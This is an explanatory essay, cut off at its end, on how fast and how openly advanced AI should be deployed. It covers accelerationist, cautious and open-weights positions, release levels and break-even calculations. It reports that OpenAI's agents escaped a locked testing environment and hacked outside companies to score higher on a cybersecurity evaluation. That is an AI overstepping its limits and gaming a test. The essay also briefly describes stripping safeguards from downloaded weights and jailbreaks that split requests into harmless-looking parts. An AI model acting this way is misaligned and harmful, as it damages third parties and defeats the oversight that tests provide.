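# How fast and how openly to deploy advanced AI: the accelerationist, cautious and open-weights positions

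## Two questions and three positions

Companies that build advanced AI have to decide when other people may use it and in what form. Governments have to decide how much of that choice to leave to the companies. Three positions dominate the argument. Accelerationists hold that developers should build and deploy advanced AI as fast as possible, with few prior restrictions. Supporters of the cautious position want release to wait for adequate testing, safeguards and rules, and some want development to wait too. Supporters of the open-weights position want developers to publish capable models for anyone to download, because they expect openness to promote safety, competition and independence. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time.

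The three positions concern two different questions, one about pace and one about openness, so they don't fit neatly on a single line from haste to restraint. People debating pace often treat two decisions as one: how fast to develop more capable models and how fast to deploy existing ones.

Development and deployment can move at different speeds. A company can develop a very strong model quickly and then keep it for its own staff for months. A law that requires tests before release slows deployment but not training. Harm can also begin before any release. In July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed that its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation.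 A rule that covered only release would not have applied to those agents. Openness is separate from both development and deployment. OpenAI offered ChatGPT to the whole public in 2022 but kept the underlying model on its own servers.

### From training to release

A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the usual stages of making a model. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and the weights shift gradually until the model predicts such material well. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and yields a "base model" with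 broad knowledge.

Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on chosen examples, which is one form of fine-tuning, or reward it for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage, and anyone who holds the weights can undo it with more fine-tuning. Developers can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from stronger ones. Because distillation relies on an existing model's outputs, it cannot directly advance the frontier, but it helps developers who are behind catch up.

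Developers alternate post-training with tests until the results meet their specifications. Some tests measure ability at mathematics or programming, and others measure dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. In red-teaming, testers try to make the model cause harm or fail. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product, adding a chat window, web access and often a filter that blocks harmful requests. The filter is separate from the weights, so a person who downloads the weights can run the model without it.

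*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) draws on five years of announced systems to distinguish six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. At the closed end, only the developer's own staff use the model, and outsiders may not know that it exists. The developer may next admit a limited group, such as security researchers or selected customers, or release a family of models in stages. A public service goes further by letting anyone send the model requests, through a website or through an application programming interface (API), which connects other software to the model. Up to this point the model is closed, meaning that users can reach it only through the developer's service, which lets the developer monitor, restrict or withdraw it.

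Publishing the weights ends that arrangement. Under controlled access, as a diagram in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) shows, the operator can monitor use, slow it, cut off a user, repair the model or retire it. After an unrestricted release, other people fine-tune the weights, merge them with other models, remove safeguards and upload the results, and the developer's tests of the original reveal little about these modified versions. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe such releases as one-directional, since a company can open a closed model at any time but nobody can close it again. Developers also do not always choose when their weights become public. Stability AI, a British start-up, first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and Solaiman recounts that somebody leaked the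 weights 12 days later.

News reports and companies often use "open source" loosely, for any model that people can download. Most of these models are only open-weight, meaning the developer publishes the weights but not the training data and code. An open-source model in the stricter sense comes with enough information about its data, code and legal permission for others to study and rebuild it. Solaiman gives BLOOM, which over 1,000 researchers built in the open, as an example of full openness. Tse and colleagues treat openness as a spectrum, and they cite definitions from the Open Source Initiative and the Linux Foundation that do the same. Hardware also limits access, since few people own machines that can run the largest models, even when the download is free.

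### The error each side fears most

What separates the three positions is less a theory of AI than a judgement about which mistake would cost most.

Accelerationists think delaying advanced AI is a mistake because they expect it to help with poverty, war and climate change. In their view, every month of delay harms people, even if nobody can identify them.

Cautious writers fear harm that nobody can undo. Some worry mainly about misuse, where people use a model to cause harm. Others worry about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, raised both concerns in July 2026, when he wrote that powerful models might be used for cyberattacks or biological attacks and might have serious alignment problems. He thought open-weight models were potentially riskier than closed ones because their developers can hardly monitor them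 and cannot withdraw them.

Supporters of open weights fear that a few companies will control advanced AI. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter from companies to policymakers, warned that relying on a few closed models would leave critical technology with a handful of providers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who is neutral on the question, described the same worry in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, writing that open weights could decide whether people enter an AI economy as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

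These fears are compatible, as the more careful advocates admit. The signatories of the Microsoft letter concede that developers cannot control released weights and that modified copies are hard to trace. Amodei grants that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses. But the fears bear on different decisions. Fear of delay is a reason to go faster, and fear of concentrated control is a reason to publish weights, but neither has much bearing on the other decision. Fear of irreversible harm can count against both, which may be why the cautious so often argue with accelerationists and open-weights advocates at the same time.

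### Pace against openness

The table roughly places some of the main participants by what they ask for or, for companies, by what they sell.

| | Open weights | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | Meta, the owner of Facebook; the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | OpenAI; "Plan C", a strategy for safety-minded companies |
| **Slow** | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain; in part the Chinese developer Z.AI | Anthropic, going by its stated policy |

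Meta fits the fast and open position well. It publishes open-weight models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in August 2026 that called for faster building of data centres and legal protection for distillation. Platformer, a technology newsletter, observed that these proposals matched the company's commercial interests. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has long argued for speed, and his firm signed the Microsoft letter.

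OpenAI is harder to place. Axios describes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a leading proponent of acceleration, and the company depends on closed models. Yet OpenAI released the gpt-oss open-weight models in August 2025, and it signed the Microsoft letter too. After OpenAI's agents escaped, Altman conceded that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" while society adjusts. Pacing here means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance, without stopping them.

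"Plan C", which Alexander wants to keep open as an option, is a more unusual position in the same cell. Buterin (2026), who opposes the plan, summarises it in *Contra Scott on SURA*. Companies that take safety seriously would race ahead and widen their lead over those that do not. When AI is close to becoming dangerously superintelligent, they would pause together and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release that system at the last moment before less careful rivals catch up. The plan combines fast development with slow deployment and closed weights. Its backers are motivated by fear of catastrophe, and they would agree with many accelerationists about how fast safety-minded companies should train models, but for nearly opposite reasons.

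Anthropic's leaders call for slower and more closely supervised frontier AI development. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, names him among the 1,324 signatories who asked the US government in a July 2026 statement to support tools for pacing AI development. Amodei denies wanting a ban on open weights. Anthropic also trains frontier models in competition with OpenAI and Google, so a critic judging by conduct could fairly move it up a row. Campaigners outside the companies go further. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories.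 That demand belongs in the slow row but in neither column, since it would apply whether or not the developer planned to release the weights.

The slow and open cell has the fewest people. Buterin objects to a closed race, even one run by well-meaning laboratories, and favours broader access to open-weight AI and stronger defences, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). His support for slowing down is conditional. When the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed a moratorium on data centres in December 2025, Buterin preferred to prepare a "pause button" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent if the danger grew, according to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*. Z.AI belongs here only on the question of deployment. It publishes its models, and it wrote the risk framework of Tse and colleagues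 jointly with Concordia AI, a safety organisation. Because developers of open-weight models cannot intervene later, the framework would have them act on warning signs earlier than developers of closed models.

### Where the positions came from

Supporters of open weights draw their confidence from the history of open-source software. In the 1980s the pioneers of open-source software rejected the belief that progress depended on companies keeping tight control of their code. Programmers who could read one another's work found faults in it and built on it, and most of the internet now runs on software made this way. The signatories of the Microsoft letter cite this history as a precedent. The precedent is imperfect because weights are billions of numbers that no one can read the way a programmer reads source code, and a developer who publishes only the weights has not published what others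 would need to rebuild them.

AI researchers had their own early test of openness in 2019. On 14 February OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would withhold the full model, the dataset and the training code because people might use them to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale. OpenAI instead published a version about 8 per cent of the full size. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

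In May 2019 OpenAI used the name "staged release" for its plan to publish a family of models gradually and assess the effects after each step. It released a version with 345 million weights and gave larger ones to selected partners in AI and security. It reasoned in part that many groups could already train a model as good as the 345-million version. Later writers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools make possible. OpenAI was reasoning in much the same way before the term became common in this debate.

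OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model that November, along with its findings. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next-largest version. The small difference made OpenAI more inclined to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used on its own. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

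A supporter of openness can say that the feared harm from GPT-2 never came, and a cautious reader can answer that nine months of study had few downsides and left the field better informed. The evidence does not settle the disagreement, since nobody knows what would have followed a full release in February, and OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. In Solaiman's timeline, which runs to 2022, developers limited or closed access to their language models more often after GPT-2, and the largest models from large companies tended to be closed. Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement with others, are now at Anthropic.

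The argument moved from release to development in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories, who included Elon Musk, wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The pause, which did not happen, would have applied to open and closed developers alike and would not have required OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4.

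By then accelerationists had a movement of their own, called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The earliest known reference to it is a May 2022 newsletter by four pseudonymous authors. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Many effective altruists worry that AI could cause human extinction. In December 2023 *Forbes* revealed that the best known of the four, "Beff Jezos", was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer. The founders drew on thermodynamics to argue that life spreads by using energy, so civilisation should grow and use ever more of it. They thought the way to do this was to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Most adherents think the risk of extinction is negligible, and expect many competing systems in a free market to contain whatever risk exists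 better than regulators could. Andreessen and the investor Garry Tan added "e/acc" to their social media profiles, though many accelerationists have never used the label. In October 2023 Andreessen published an essay, "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", which argued that people would die if AI was slowed down.

The older philosophical accelerationism, which runs from the French thinkers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari in the 1970s to Nick Land in 1990s Britain, is about intensifying the forces of capitalism to transform society. Some far-right extremists use the same word for attempts to hasten social collapse through racial violence, but they have nothing to do with the debate over AI.

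At the start of December 2026 the strongest publicly available models were closed and American. Zvi (2026), in *AI #197*, a weekly survey of AI news, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. OpenAI's main rivals, Anthropic and Google, also rely on closed models for their business. The best open-weight models came from China and were less capable. In August Alexander put the lag at about six months, while *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate of six months to a year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, had come close enough to American performance to alarm Silicon Valley. If the lag holds, people will be able to download a model that can do much of what GPT-6.2 Astra can before the end of 2027,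 even if OpenAI doesn't release its own weights.

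## The cost of delay

The accelerationist argument against delay has four premises:

1. Advanced AI will bring very large benefits, especially in medicine and economic growth.
2. Each year of delay forfeits some of those benefits.
3. Developers and governments can correct most harms after deployment.
4. Restricting AI before deployment costs more than it saves.

If all four hold, developers should deploy as fast as they can.

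### From the manifesto to gradual deployment

In his manifesto, Andreessen argues that an economy can grow through a larger population, greater use of natural resources or better technology. Population growth is slowing and resources are limited, so he concludes that only technology can keep living standards rising. He trusts markets to direct it because millions of buyers and sellers each know something about what people need, and no central planner can collect all that knowledge. A regulator deciding in advance which AI systems are acceptable would face the same difficulty. In medicine, he considers deaths that an AI could have prevented "a form of murder" if somebody stopped that AI from existing.

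Most of this concerns technology in general, and a reader can accept the history while doubting that it applies to AI. The statistician Nate Silver agreed with 84 per cent of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements but objected to accelerationism where AI might threaten human survival.

Most adherents of e/acc consider that threat negligible, so they see delay as harmful, with almost no benefit. Some would rather give money to technology companies than to charities, because they regard profitable innovation as a kind of philanthropy. Their appeal to thermodynamics adds little to the case against delay, because even if life tends to use more and more energy, people alive today wouldn't necessarily gain from speeding up the process.

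A more careful version of the argument against delay is that developers and society learn from gradual deployment. A developer releases a somewhat better model, and users run into faults that its testers missed. The developer fixes them while schools, employers and lawmakers adjust, and then releases the next model. If the developer instead trains three generations in private and releases only the last, everyone has to adjust to a much larger change at once. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists related arguments against slowing down: faster work now might make later progress smoother, and safety research may go better just before developers build the dangerous systems.

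The argument for gradual deployment supports releasing each model promptly more strongly than it supports training the next one quickly, because people need time to learn from each release. Prices, jobs and laws change slowly, and if new models arrive faster than institutions can respond, institutions learn little from the extra releases. Someone persuaded by this argument could consistently favor both prompt deployment and slower development.

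### What AI achieved in 2026, and who needed access

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The conjecture, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that separate tools compared the conclusion with a vetted statement of the hypothesis, and that several checking programs accepted the proof.

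Hardly anyone expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis so soon. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that as recently as July the forecasting site Metaculus had put a proof in the 2040s. The result came at the end of half a year of similar ones. In September OpenAI announced that its model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. In October the company released hundreds of results at once. Most of them came from a single prompt, according to reporting that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

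These results strongly support the premise that advanced AI can bring large benefits, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. Medicine is harder because researchers testing a drug have to wait to see how it affects patients, while a proof checker can accept or reject a proof without real-world testing. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. The accelerationist argument depends heavily on medicine, because delay does less lasting harm in mathematics. If Alpöge had found his proof a year later, mathematicians would have lost a year's use of it, whereas a patient who died during that year could not benefit from a later cure at all.

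Most of the mathematics did not depend on public release either. Alpöge, who worked at Anthropic, chose the approach and guided Claude through months of work, though by his account Claude far outpaced him near the end. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported that OpenAI used an internal model for Navier–Stokes. In August Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described how an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent.

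Giving a few outside experts access can also be enough to produce research gains. Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in 2025. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have got any one of those results in a few months, so the gain came from covering so many fields at once.

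Wide access did help with checking. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a long draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had tried to prove a more general form of the hypothesis without AI. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that within hours, readers using several AI models had found problems in the draft. Outsiders could not have done this with a model available only inside one company.

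Software verification falls between these cases. A programmer states a property, for example that no input can make a program overwrite memory it should not touch. An AI model writes a proof that the program has this property, and a checker confirms the proof. Everyone who runs the program is then safer, whether or not they can use the model. But there are far more programs than any laboratory could verify, so the benefit grows as more programmers get access to the model.

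A rule that delayed public release but let laboratories and chosen scientists keep working would therefore have held back little of the mathematics done in 2026. It would hold back more of the everyday productivity gains, which come only when many people use a model, and nearly all of the learning from deployment. The argument about preventable deaths is mostly an argument against slowing development, though it also supports giving medical researchers early access.

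The same results alarm the cautious. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign. In his view, the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. Accelerationists can answer that progress will be slower than he fears, but then they must expect cures to come more slowly too. Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, writing that people who oppose pacing want AI to go fast but describe a future that is "not all that fast".

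### A break-even sum

About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of the world's 8 billion, die each year. Suppose that launching advanced AI would either prevent nearly all deaths immediately or kill everyone, and that only people now alive count. A year's delay would then lead to up to 60 million deaths that an earlier launch could have prevented, but it would save lives if researchers used the year to make the launch safer.

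If a year's work lowers the chance of killing everyone from 5 to 4 per cent, it saves 1 per cent of 8 billion people on average, or 80 million. That is more than 60 million, so the delay pays. If the chance falls only from 5 to 4.5 per cent, the delay saves 40 million and does not pay. The exact condition is

p₀ − p₁ > (1 − p₁) × D/N

where p₀ is the risk of launching now, p₁ the risk of launching in a year, D the number of deaths in the year and N the population. The factor (1 − p₁) appears because a launch that fails would not have saved the people who died waiting. With a risk of about 5 per cent, the threshold is roughly 0.7 percentage points.

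Both sides can therefore argue about the size of the risk and how fast research reduces it, not only about attitude. On these assumptions, a person who puts the whole risk at 0.5 per cent should not accept even one year's delay, because safety work could not cut the risk by the 0.7 points needed to justify it. A person who starts at 20 per cent and expects research to remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year should accept about ten years. The risk falls by 2 points in the first year, and the yearly reduction first falls below 0.7 points in the eleventh.

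The assumptions favour speed in some places and caution in others:

- **Fewer preventable deaths.** If AI could prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold halves to about 0.4 points.
- **Life-years instead of lives.** Most people who die in a given year are old. Suppose AI would give each person ten more years, and that the average person now has 40 left. A year's delay costs 60 million people ten years each, or 600 million life-years. Extinction would cost 8 billion people 50 years each, or 400 billion. The threshold falls to 0.15 points. If AI instead restored everyone to youth, the old would lose about as much as the young by dying, and the threshold would stay near 0.7.
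- **Later benefits.** A ten-year wait for cures after the launch changes less than one might expect, since a delayed launch still pushes every cure back by a year. The cost does fall if doctors and manufacturers can use the extra year to prepare, or if existing models already provide some of the benefit.
- **Future people.** If 100 billion future people count equally and extinction would prevent their lives, the threshold drops below 0.06 points.

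The threshold also assumes that the year buys some safety. A delay that leaves the risk where it was costs lives at any threshold.

### Bostrom on whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has reached nearly opposite conclusions about delay, depending on whose lives he counted. His 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" counts all the lives that a technologically advanced civilisation could support. Every year of delay loses a vast number of these possible lives, but extinction loses all of them. If a successful civilisation would last a billion years, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 1 per cent of that time, or ten million years of delay. On this view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make survival more likely.

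Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who already exist. He compares launching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the risk x of killing everyone satisfies

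(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. More generally, launching beats never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life before and after. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives instead of rejuvenating them, and did not improve their quality of life, the limit would fall from 97 to 33 per cent.

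The 97 per cent figure is easy to misread because it comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. It also rests on the assumption that a small chance of an enormously long life makes up for a very large chance of dying soon, a bet few people would take. It leaves out what people want for their children or for humanity after they die. Bostrom explicitly sets aside the interests of future generations and presents the paper as one part of a fuller judgement.

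His later calculations let people wait while safety improves, and give much less extreme answers. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each row after the first adds an assumption: that people value distant years less, that life after the launch would be twice as good, and that each extra year is worth less to someone who already expects many.

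| | 50% risk, no safety progress | 20% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 50% risk, falling by a tenth a year | 20% risk, halving each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years only | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years |
| With 3% yearly discounting | Never launch | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Also with better life afterwards | Launch now | Launch now | 6.7 years | 1.9 years |
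| Also with diminishing value of extra years | Launch now | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.3 years |

The optimal delay is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If safety improves very quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it barely improves, waiting achieves little unless the risk is extremely high.

For a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth a year, the break-even sum gave a wait of about ten years, while Bostrom's first row gives eight months. Most of the gap comes from the death rate. His waiting times fit a yearly risk of death of 2.5 per cent, which corresponds to 40 remaining years if the risk is the same at every age. The actual figure is about 0.75 per cent because deaths are concentrated in old age. Spreading them evenly therefore overstates the deaths during a short delay about threefold. The calculation is a good guide to which assumptions matter, but not a sound basis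 for setting a launch date.

Bostrom advises developing general AI quickly and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A pause is most valuable when it reduces risk quickly, and researchers can probably do this best when they have a finished system to study. Advocates of learning through gradual deployment recommend almost the opposite, releasing each new system to the public early. An accelerationist who uses both arguments has to explain when a system becomes too dangerous to learn about by releasing it.

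### Jones on growth

The economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for becoming richer. In the simple model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by a rate g and kills everyone with probability δ. After T years consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). People should continue until

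v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American v is about 6, since a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000. As people grow richer, v rises, because they have more to lose and an extra dollar means less to them.

Suppose AI produces growth (g) of 10 per cent a year with a yearly extinction risk (δ) of 1 per cent. People should then use it until v reaches g/δ, which is 10. How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, about 57 per cent richer,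 having accepted a 4 per cent chance. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, they should not start, because g/δ is 5 and v is already 6.

Jones made up the risks of 1 and 2 per cent for illustration. His second model avoids guessing them by working out the largest one-time risk worth taking:

δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI)

U is the total well-being of present and future people, with later years discounted. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year.

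| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ (relative risk aversion) at 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk of extinction, while halving the death rate justifies a great deal. Extra wealth matters less the more people have, but a year of life lost to cancer is the same kind of loss as a year lost to extinction. The case for speed is much stronger when it rests on medicine than on growth, the argument Andreessen's manifesto starts with. Jones adds that poorer people should be more willing to accept the risk, since extra consumption does more for them. The richest people stand to lose the most, though several of the most vocal accelerationists are very rich.

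Jones also complicates the lesson of "Astronomical Waste". When he gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent with γ at 2 if AI brings only infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because every later generation would live longer too. This result assumes that the choice is between using AI now and never using it. If people could get the same medicine ten years later at lower risk, giving the long future more weight would favour waiting, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

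Jones says that waiting for safer AI may be best and that his models leave out this option. He says they also treat a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of people, which many would reject. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended Jones's first model to allow pauses. A correction in August 2025 fixed a programming error, and some pauses turned out to be optimal after all.

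Jones also observes that AI capable enough to transform living standards is the AI most likely to endanger humanity, which is a problem for both sides. An accelerationist who counts a superintelligence's cures as benefits can't easily judge the risks by today's chatbots. Cautious writers who think superintelligence is near have to admit that many people could die because of a delay.

### The accelerationist case for pacing

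Some people who want rapid progress think a slower start would achieve it. Rao (2026) puts it this way in the subtitle of *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The phrase adapts a military saying about haste.

*PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides* is a half-joking essay whose title refers to PauseAI, a movement that calls for slowing AI down, and to the accelerationists. It argues that an accelerationist who wants decades of progress should accept reasonable safety measures now, before an accident leads to an open-ended slowdown. The essay's premise is that the speed of AI development depends on policy, which depends on public opinion, and that visible disasters move opinion more than statistics do. Nuclear power is statistically safer than fossil fuels, but its growth stalled for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl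 and Fukushima.

This calculation is simpler than Bostrom's or Jones's because it measures both sides in lost time. Suppose a disaster would bring 20 years of near-standstill. A year's caution then saves more time than it takes, on average, if it lowers the chance of that disaster by more than five percentage points. The calculation doesn't depend on how much future generations count, or on whether AI could cause extinction. Altman's remark about pacing after OpenAI's agents escaped is some evidence that a disaster would slow development, since that incident was far smaller than a nuclear accident.

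Accelerationists can reply with the same history. Andreessen blames the stagnation of nuclear power on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they know it is safe. On his account, caution did the lasting damage, so more caution would repeat the mistake. Regulators may also keep a temporary rule long after it is needed, and if a country restrains its own developers, rivals may not follow. Another reply is that gradual deployment lets developers learn from small failures what to fix, while a society that adopts AI late may face its first serious accident with a more powerful system and less experience.

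One reader of the switch-sides essay pointed out that all three nuclear disasters involved peaceful uses, so the analogy is of little use for understanding an arms race. The distinction matters for accelerationists because if public fear stopped medical and commercial AI while armed forces kept developing theirs, people would lose many of the benefits and still face much of the danger.

The essay's writer disowned the proposal that the two movements swap tactics, warning that clever schemes in complex systems can have irreversible effects. One commenter recognised the joke but still agreed that e/acc would do better to accept a slowdown now to get more powerful AI later. That view is defensible against most of the replies if the restriction has a fixed end and gives researchers something specific to do, such as testing a finished model before release. It is harder to defend for an open-ended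 moratorium, because Andreessen's worry about rules that never expire applies most strongly there. Bostrom favours a short pause in many of his scenarios but warns that a badly implemented one could do more harm than good.

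## Time to test before release

Most supporters of the cautious position want a limited delay of this kind, in which people test a finished model before the public gets it. They argue that:

1. Some harms from AI cannot be undone, or spread faster than anyone can correct them.
2. Tests before release find a useful share of the faults that would cause such harms.
3. Developers do not bear the full cost when a model fails.
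4. A developer should therefore have to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. An accelerationist would release a model whose safety is uncertain and keep it available until somebody demonstrates a danger, while a cautious regulator would hold it back until the developer produces better evidence.

### Why the developer should carry the burden

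The first premise covers a fairly small set of harms. If a model gives bad tax advice, the developer can correct the model and the taxpayer can usually file again. But nobody can take back a released pathogen or private records that a thief has copied. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei adds that severe biological risks may be much harder to manage than cyber risks, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

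The second and third premises are matters of degree. Suppose that one new model in twenty has a serious fault, that the fault would do as much harm to society as losing 100 months of the model's benefits, and that a month of tests finds 40 per cent of such faults. Testing then prevents harm equal to two months of benefits on average (0.05 × 0.4 × 100) and gives up one month of benefits, so society should want the tests. A developer that would pay for only a tenth of the damage saves the equivalent of 0.2 months of benefits by testing. If it bears the whole loss from waiting, it will skip the tests.

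Accelerationists can fairly reply that developers don't collect all the benefits of an early release either. If a developer earns only a tenth of what its users gain, a month's delay costs it 0.1 months' worth of those gains, and it will run the tests without being forced to. The third premise therefore holds only if the share of the harm that falls on others is larger than the share of the benefit that goes to others. That is likely for catastrophes, since a company cannot lose more than it owns. Competition also supports the premise, because customers who can't get one company's model will use a rival's, so a delay may hurt the company far more than it hurts society.

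Making developers easier to sue would narrow the gap without requiring any test before release. In October 2026, a House Democrat floated draft legislation to do this, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and the people harmed cannot collect more than the company has.

Developers also hold most of the evidence. According to The Decoder, METR, a non-profit that assesses AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, says outsiders investigating a model that misbehaved need to run it themselves, read complete transcripts of its work, interview staff and search the training data. An outsider who had to prove a model dangerous would depend on the developer for all of this access.

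Calling for tests before release does not mean demanding perfect safety or a long wait. Aviation regulators approve aircraft knowing that some will crash, but they ask manufacturers to show that crashes will be rare. By the break-even calculation for extinction risk, a month of testing is worth the delay if it lowers that risk by about 0.06 percentage points.

People can also support such tests and still want AI's benefits quickly. Amodei thinks medical regulators are more likely to hold back AI's benefits than to let through serious dangers. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the American and European approval systems, and he wants regulators to prepare now to accept AI simulations in place of some slow experiments. An accelerationist worried about preventable deaths could fully support that half of his essay. Other cautious writers go further and want to slow development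 itself.

### What red-teamers find and miss

Red-teamers usually start by asking a model directly for dangerous help. They then disguise the request, for example by splitting it into harmless-looking parts, and the developer strengthens the safeguards against whatever worked. A jailbreak is a way round the safeguards. Universal jailbreaks work for a wide range of forbidden requests, while narrow ones work only in particular cases.

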